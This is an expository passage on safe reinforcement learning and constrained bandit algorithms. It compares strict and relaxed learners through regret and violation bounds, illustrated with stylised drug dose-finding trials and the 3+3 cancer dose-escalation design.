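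Here ρ is the Slater constant again.

The first algorithm, a relaxed learner, shifts its policy toward lower losses after each episode and then moves to the nearest policy in the outer set.

The third algorithm is strict. It takes the policy that the first algorithm would choose and, with some probability, plays the known safe policy instead. It sets this probability by assuming the worst about costs and transitions. In the ten-week example, with a limit of 5 and a known treatment that costs 4, the new policy might cost as much as 10 at the start. The learner may then use it for one patient in six, because

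(5/6)·4 + (1/6)·10 = 5.

Once the data bring the upper bound on the new policy's cost down to 5.5, the learner can use that policy for two patients in three. When the bound reaches 5, the learner no longer needs the known safe treatment. If the safe treatment has a cost of 4.9 instead of 4, only one patient in 51 gets the new policy at first.

This is the same method as in the trial that gave an untested treatment to a fifth of the patients, and it has the same drawback for those randomly assigned the new policy.

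The second algorithm starts without a safe policy and has to find one. It runs two learning procedures against each other, one choosing policies with low cost and the other selecting the limit that is currently hardest to meet. After enough episodes, the total slack of the policies it has tried is too large to be due to chance. A random choice among these policies then serves as the safe policy, and the algorithm continues like the third one. It can break the limits only during the search, whose length does not depend on T.

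That length is formally a constant, but for H = 10, ρ = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, its proven upper bound is more than nine billion episodes, even without two further terms that would increase it. Halving ρ multiplies the bound by 16. Stradi and colleagues note that a better learning procedure would reduce the fourth powers in the bound to squares, lowering it to about 96,000 episodes. For ordinary numbers of patients, the first algorithm's √T bound on violation is the more useful guarantee.

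The strict algorithm's regret bound is larger than the relaxed algorithm's by a factor of H² divided by the square of the slack, which is at most 1. With H = 10, the factor is 100 when the slack is 1 and 10,000 when it is 0.1. Stradi and colleagues attribute this factor to the mismatch between the policy the strict algorithm updates and the one it plays.

Part of this factor is unavoidable because of the √T/ρ lower bound mentioned earlier. A slack of 0.1 multiplies the worst-case lower bound by 10 and the upper bound by 100. The version of the lower bound that Stradi and colleagues prove also applies to learners that are not strict, as long as their violation grows more slowly than √T. For instance, the factor 1/ρ remains if the learner is allowed a violation of T^(0.4), and it disappears only when the violation is of order √T.

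### Limits at every step

A limit on the total over ten weeks allows one very bad week if the other nine are mild. This is too weak for some applications, since a car that keeps its distance on average can still crash. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, therefore require every action to be safe and count the violation at each step separately, so that a safe step cannot make up for an unsafe one.

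They assume that every state has at least one safe action, but their learner starts without knowing which actions are safe. The assumption matters more here than in a bandit problem because, without it, an early action could lead to a state where every choice breaks the limit. The number of states may be infinite, but the transitions and rewards must be linear in d known features of the state and action.

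The algorithm, LSVI-AE (the last two letters stand for aggressive exploration), is optimistic about both reward and safety. In each state it chooses the action with the highest value of

(optimistic future reward) − Z·(lowest plausible excess over the limit, or zero if that is negative).

The penalty weight Z is at least about k in episode k. Future rewards are at most H, so with H = 10 the learner rejects any action that certainly exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 by episode 100, and by more than 0.01 by episode 1,000. It freely tries actions that might be safe. Wei and colleagues argue that taking these risks early makes most later episodes safer, because the learner learns sooner which actions to avoid.

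For linear costs, and up to logarithms, the regret over T episodes is of order √(d³H⁴T) and the total violation of order H√(dT). They also state lower bounds of Hd√(HT) for the regret and √(HT) for the violation. With d = 5, H = 10 and T = 10,000:

| | Upper bound | Lower bound | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 112,000 | 15,800 | 100,000 |
| Total violation | 2,240 | 320 | 100,000, if no step exceeds the limit by more than 1 |

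At this length, the regret bound is larger than the worst possible regret, but the violation bound is already informative. In both rows, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(dH), about 7, and grow at the same rate in T.

The lower bound for a single unknown dose implied that either the regret or the violation must be large, but a learner could always avoid violation by giving no drug. Here the violation itself has a lower bound. This is plausible when the learner knows no safe action, because finding one is then a bandit problem with violation in place of regret.

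Strict methods exist for limits at every step, but they need far more prior knowledge. A 2021 algorithm by Sanae Amani, Christos Thrampoulidis and Lin Yang requires a known safe action for every state, costs that are linear in the features, and star-convex action sets. According to the comparison in the paper on aggressive exploration, its regret is also of order √(d³H⁴T). A 2023 algorithm by Shi, Liang and Shroff instead requires a known network of safe states and the moves between them, and its regret bound grows as a safety margin shrinks.

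## When the stricter guarantee is worth its cost

How a designer should weigh regret against total violation depends on how a breach does harm, which bounds on the two quantities don't capture. The one-drug trial is simple enough to work out several cases. With a = 0.5, a limit of 0.25 and a noise level of 1, the strict rule missed about 800 units of benefit over 10,000 patients, and the relaxed rule had a total violation of about 340. The plain rule, which uses the estimate without a margin, missed 160 units and had a total violation of 80. The figures below rest on the same simplifications.

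### A price per unit of excess

Suppose each unit of score above the limit does as much harm as losing p units of benefit. If only shortfalls count as regret, the strict and relaxed rules do equally well at p = 800/340, or about 2.4.

This leaves out the extra benefit to patients above the limit. An excess of 340 in the score corresponds to 680 extra units of dose, so the relaxed rule's net loss is 340p − 680, and the break-even value of p rises to about 4.4. For the plain rule, the extra benefit and the shortfalls cancel, so the net loss is 80p.

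| Price p | Strict rule | Plain rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 400 | 1,020 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,600 | 6,120 |

One unit of score brings two units of benefit here, so doctors who knew a would ignore the limit if the price were below 2. Among prices high enough for the limit to matter, the relaxed rule is the best of the three only up to about 2.6. The plain rule is best from there up to 10, and the strict rule above 10.

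A designer can also choose a margin between these rules. A slightly higher dose always adds benefit, and it adds harm only if the dose is already above the limit, in which case the harm is p/2 times the added benefit. Raising the dose therefore pays as long as the chance of being above the limit is below 2/p. At p = 4 that chance is 50%, which gives the plain rule. At p = 80 it is 2.5%, which is the chance that the upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true value, so the best choice is the strict rule. (This looks at one patient at a time and ignores what the readings are worth to later patients.)

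In the two-drug simulation, the break-even price between DOSLB and Safe-LTS was about 9. It would have been only 2 for a strict method that stayed as close to the limit as DOSLB did.

### A price per breach

Now suppose that every breach counts the same, whatever its size. A regulator might fine a firm for each day above an emission limit, or a trial might have to report each overdosed patient. A bound on total violation barely limits the number of breaches, because many tiny breaches can add up to a small total.

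Relaxed learners tend to break the limit by small amounts in many rounds. If a learner exceeds the limit by about 1/√t in round t, its total excess over T rounds is about 2√T, but it breaks the limit in every round. In the one-drug trial, the relaxed rule exceeds the limit by 0.17 at patient 100 and by 0.02 at patient 10,000, and it breaks the limit for everyone in between. If each breach carries a fixed penalty c, the total penalty is about 10,000·c.

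With the extra benefit included, the relaxed rule beats the strict one only if the penalty for a breach is less than about 0.15, or 30% of the benefit of one ideal treatment. Over a million patients, the break-even penalty drops to about 0.016, because the total penalty grows like T while the strict rule's regret grows like √T. The plain rule does not solve the problem, since it still breaks the limit for about half of the patients.

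DOSLB also tends to choose unsafe mixtures, and the analysis by Chen and colleagues explains why. Once DOSLB has identified the right binding limits, its mixture gives at least as much benefit as the best safe mixture. No other safe mixture does, so unless DOSLB chooses exactly the best safe mixture, its choice must be unsafe.

DOSLB would not choose a mixture just inside the limit. Suppose it were about to give the full dose of the first drug and 0.48 of the second, where the true limit allows 0.5. The true weights are among the plausible ones, so a mixture with 0.49 of the second drug is also in the outer set. DOSLB would choose that mixture instead because its predicted benefit is higher. The same reasoning applies up to 0.5, and beyond 0.5 as long as some plausible weights still allow it.

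This is not quite always true, because DOSLB can also pick a corner formed only by known rules, such as the full dose of the first drug alone, and some of those corners are safe. But it rarely does so once it has enough readings.

### Harm only beyond a tolerance

The comparison changes if small excesses do no harm. In the one-drug trial, suppose harm starts at a score of 0.30 instead of 0.25. The relaxed rule exceeds 0.30 for about 1,180 patients, by a total of about 45. However long the trial runs, that total grows only because intervals that hold in all rounds at once must slowly widen. The strict rule misses 800 over 10,000 patients and about 8,000 over a million.

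The DOSLB theorem gives a similar result for several drugs. Both the regret and the violation beyond a fixed tolerance are of order log²T. Going from 10,000 to a million patients multiplies log²T by 2.25 and √T by 10.

If doctors know that 0.30 is harmless, they can give the strict learner 0.30 as its limit. In the one-drug trial, its doses then fall short of 0.5 only for about the first 2,000 patients, with a total shortfall of about 140. Chen and colleagues argue that a tolerance would not help strict methods, which stay near their safe start for a long time and would still have regret of order √T. Their argument holds for a strict learner that still uses the nominal limit.

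This gives a break-even point of about 3 when compared with the relaxed rule's 45. The relaxed learner's main advantage is that it needs neither a safe starting point nor advance knowledge of the tolerance.

### A breach that cannot be undone

When a breach can end the experiment or kill someone, the size of the largest breach is what matters, and relaxed learners make their largest breaches early. Before DOSLB has any readings, every mixture could be safe, and its optimistic estimate of benefit is highest for the largest mixture. In the two-drug trial, it therefore gives the first patient the full dose of both drugs, which scores twice the limit.

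In the one-drug trial, suppose that an average score above 0.40 causes irreversible damage, which costs K units of benefit once. With a = 0.5, the relaxed rule gives about the first 120 patients such a dose, so the damage is certain. A strict learner with a failure probability of 1% causes it with a probability of at most 1%. It is the better choice if

K > 0.01·K + 800,

or K above about 810.

Before the trial, the doctors may think the drug is probably mild. Let q be the probability that the full dose would cause the damage. As a rough guide, the stricter guarantee is then better if K·(q − δ) is more than 800. For q = 10% and δ = 1%, K must exceed about 8,900. If q is no larger than δ, the guarantee adds no protection beyond the doctors' own judgement.

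The 1% is an upper bound. Even when the confidence interval misses the true value, the strict learner usually exceeds the dose limit only slightly, so a disaster is much less likely than a breach.

All of this assumes that the model of the constraint is right. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets out the usual conditions. The score must be linear in the action, the sizes of the weights and actions must have known bounds, and the designer must know an upper bound on the noise level. The learner uses these bounds to set the width of its confidence region. If the true noise is twice the assumed level, a one-sided check meant to fail 1% of the time fails about 12%.

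Assuming the wrong shape can do more damage. Suppose the true score is the square of the dose, so the best safe dose is still 0.5. The learner assumes a straight line and has 100 readings at a dose of 0.25, with a noise level of 0.1. Their average is about 0.0625, and with a confidence width of 0.027 the learner concludes that the slope a is at most 0.36. It then certifies a dose of 0.70 as safe, but that dose scores 0.49, almost twice the limit of 0.25. Reducing δ would hardly help, because the error comes from the straight-line assumption, not from noise.

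Dragazis and Pacchiano allow for curved responses, but their learner must know the curve in advance. They suggest estimating it from earlier studies, so the guarantee depends on the quality of those studies.

### A relaxed learner with a tightened limit

A designer can also run a relaxed learner against a limit stricter than the real one by ε. A result for this case follows from Chen and colleagues' theorem on violations beyond a tolerance, though they do not state it.

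An action that breaks the real limit exceeds the tightened limit by more than ε. The theorem bounds the sum of such excesses, so

total violation is of order d²·log²T / min(G, ε),

where G is the smallest uncertainty at which DOSLB could still bet on the wrong limits, now computed for the tightened problem.

The tightened limit also lowers the benefit of the best permitted mixture. If one unit of the limit is worth μ units of benefit (μ is 2 in both trials), then

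regret is at most of order μ·ε·T + d²·log²T / G.

For a fixed problem, the regret bound is of order εT and the violation bound is of order log²T/ε. Their product does not depend on ε, so halving the violation bound doubles the main term of the regret bound. The derivation requires that some mixture satisfies the tightened limit and that the theorem's condition on the binding constraints still holds.

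Tightening the limit also reduces the number of breaches. A breach requires an uncertainty above ε, so the argument that limited DOSLB's wrong bets also limits breaches to order d²·log²T/ε², where there could otherwise be up to T. The tightened limit is therefore useful when each breach carries a fixed penalty regardless of its size.

For the one-drug trial with 10,000 patients, the relaxed rule gives these figures:

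| Rule | Regret | Total violation | Patients above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, real limit | 0 | 340 | 10,000 |
| Relaxed, tightened by 0.02 | 3 | 140 | 8,300 |
| Relaxed, tightened by 0.05 | 420 | 43 | 1,100 |
| Relaxed, tightened by 0.10 | 1,390 | 16 | 210 |
| Strict | 800 | 0 | 0 |

Tightening by 0.02 removes more than half of the violation with almost no loss in performance, because the relaxed rule's doses were too high. Tightening by 0.10 is worse than the strict rule on every measure. The theorem's bound is much looser than these figures. Ignoring constants, it allows a violation of about 1,700 at ε = 0.05, compared with 43 in the table.

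The tightening ε must shrink as the trial gets longer. If ε stays at 0.05 for a million patients, the violation is still about 43, but the regret rises to about 92,500, compared with 8,000 for the strict rule.

#### When a strict learner does better

Suppose again that each unit of excess costs p. The best ε is then of order d·log T·√(p/(μT)), and the combined bill is about 2·d·log T·√(μpT). The bound for a strict learner is of order (1 + Δ/Γ)·d·√T, up to logarithms, where Δ is the reward gap of its safe start and Γ its slack. Without constants and logarithms, the strict learner wins if

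1 + Δ/Γ < 2·√(μp).

In the two-drug trial, a strict learner that starts from no treatment has a factor of 5, so it does better when the penalty for violations is above about 3. With a poor start, the factor is 11 and the penalty has to exceed 15. These thresholds come from comparing upper bounds, so they are rough. If the learner can't learn about better actions from the safe start, the strict learner's regret is linear, and no moderate penalty justifies using it.

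A strict learner does especially well when the best action is not at the limit. Moradipari and colleagues study a learner with a known baseline treatment, where every treatment it chooses must have an average benefit of at least a fixed share of the baseline's. If the baseline has a benefit of 0.4 and the learner may give up 10% of it, every choice must reach 0.36. If the best treatment has a benefit of 0.5, it exceeds this minimum by 0.14, so the learner can certify it without knowing its benefit exactly.

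Their algorithms use the baseline only on the order of log T times. One of them has regret of order d√T·log T, the usual order without a safety requirement. So when the limit does not bind at the best action, the strict guarantee adds little regret.

A strict method also lets the designer tune exploration without losing the safety guarantee. S-COLTS explores using random noise, and its proof requires a lot of it. Gangrade and Saligrama recommend much less in practice. They note that the safety guarantee holds for any amount because the final step always moves the action into the inner set, so reducing the noise can affect regret but not safety.

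*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Xin Liu et al., 2021) presents a method, related to the tightened limit, that brings the net violation to zero after a fixed number of rounds. Its bounds get worse as the feasible region shrinks, and the violation in the early rounds depends strongly on the number of constraints.

### The case for soft limits

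Chen and colleagues defend relaxed learning on practical grounds. A patient's health responds gradually to a drop in liver function, so a drop slightly above the limit has almost the same effect as one at the limit. Engineers also choose components with large factors of safety, so a small overload doesn't break them.

They add that most methods constrain only the average, while individual outcomes vary widely. In the one-drug trial, suppose the noise level is 0.1 and a patient suffers real harm at a score above 0.45. At the limit, with an average of 0.25, this happens to 2.3% of patients. An average of 0.26 raises the share to 2.9%, which the doctors may accept, but an average of 0.35 raises it to 16%. The argument therefore supports frequent small breaches but not the large ones at the start of learning.

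The defence also assumes that the margin has no other use. Engineers add a safety factor to cover bad materials, unexpected loads and errors in their calculations. A relaxed learner uses part of this margin in almost every round, because its choices exceed the limit by design. If a load is then higher than expected, less margin remains to absorb it.

Dragazis and Pacchiano object that an average limit can permit a catastrophe in a single round, and that aggressive actions often have less predictable results. A faster robot arm, for example, may end up in a wider range of positions. In such cases, actions that exceed the limit on average also have more variable results, so the share of harmed patients rises faster than in the calculation above.

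The stricter guarantee matters most when every trial has to be safe. When Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their drone, every test flight had to stay above the performance threshold, because a good average over thirty flights would not have undone a crash on the second. The same is true when the learner controls a passenger aircraft or treats a patient.

### Dose escalation in early cancer trials

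Doctors who test new cancer drugs face almost the same problem as the learner in the one-drug trial and have established rules for it. They look for the highest dose at which the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect too severe to accept, stays at a target level. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts the usual targets at around 20–33%, so doctors who stay within the limit still accept serious harm to up to a third of the patients who get that dose.

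The most common method is the 3+3 design. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* describes its safe start, a dose that researchers consider safe from animal data or from experience with other diseases. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* gives the rules for each dose:

1. Three patients join one at a time, at least seven days apart.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next group gets the next higher dose.
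3. If exactly one does, three more patients get the same dose.
4. If two or more do, the trial stops.

If only one of the six patients in step 3 has a toxicity, the dose may go up. When a trial stops because of toxicity, the recommended dose is the next lower dose, according to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*.

The 3+3 design has a safe start and moves up in steps, but it is not strict in the sense of learning theory. With a toxicity probability of r, a dose passes with probability

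(1 − r)³ + 3r·(1 − r)⁵.

A dose that severely harms half of patients (r = 50%) passes about 17% of the time, and the next group then gets an even higher dose. A strict learner with a failure probability of 1% could not work this way. The design also often has to exceed the highest tolerable dose to find it.

The method protects patients by limiting how large a breach can be and how many of them it affects. Each increase is a single step, and at most six patients get a dose before the rules require a decision. *A multi-centre, phase 1a/1b dose escalation and expansion study*, on a drug for breast cancer and other solid tumours, used a variant of the method with a target of 28%. Its planned doses rose from 2.6 to 7.4 mg/kg in steps of 0.6, so each increase was at most 23% of the previous dose. A relaxed learner that starts with the full dose has no such protection.

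Some designs also allow more risk at first and less later. In *An information-theoretic approach for selecting arms in clinical trials* (2017), a treatment counts as safe if the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 45% is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 1, so that doctors can test every treatment, and falls by 0.035 with each patient, reaching 0.3 after 20 patients. The paper gives an ethical reason for having a safety rule, which is that only a few patients should get highly toxic treatments. The number of patients harmed therefore matters, and a bound on total violation does not control it.

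Caution can also harm patients. According to *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, most responses to treatment occur at 80–120% of the highest tolerable dose, and a dose that is too low can cause a later trial to fail. A cautious trial may therefore give its patients too little of a drug that could have helped them, and future patients may never get it.
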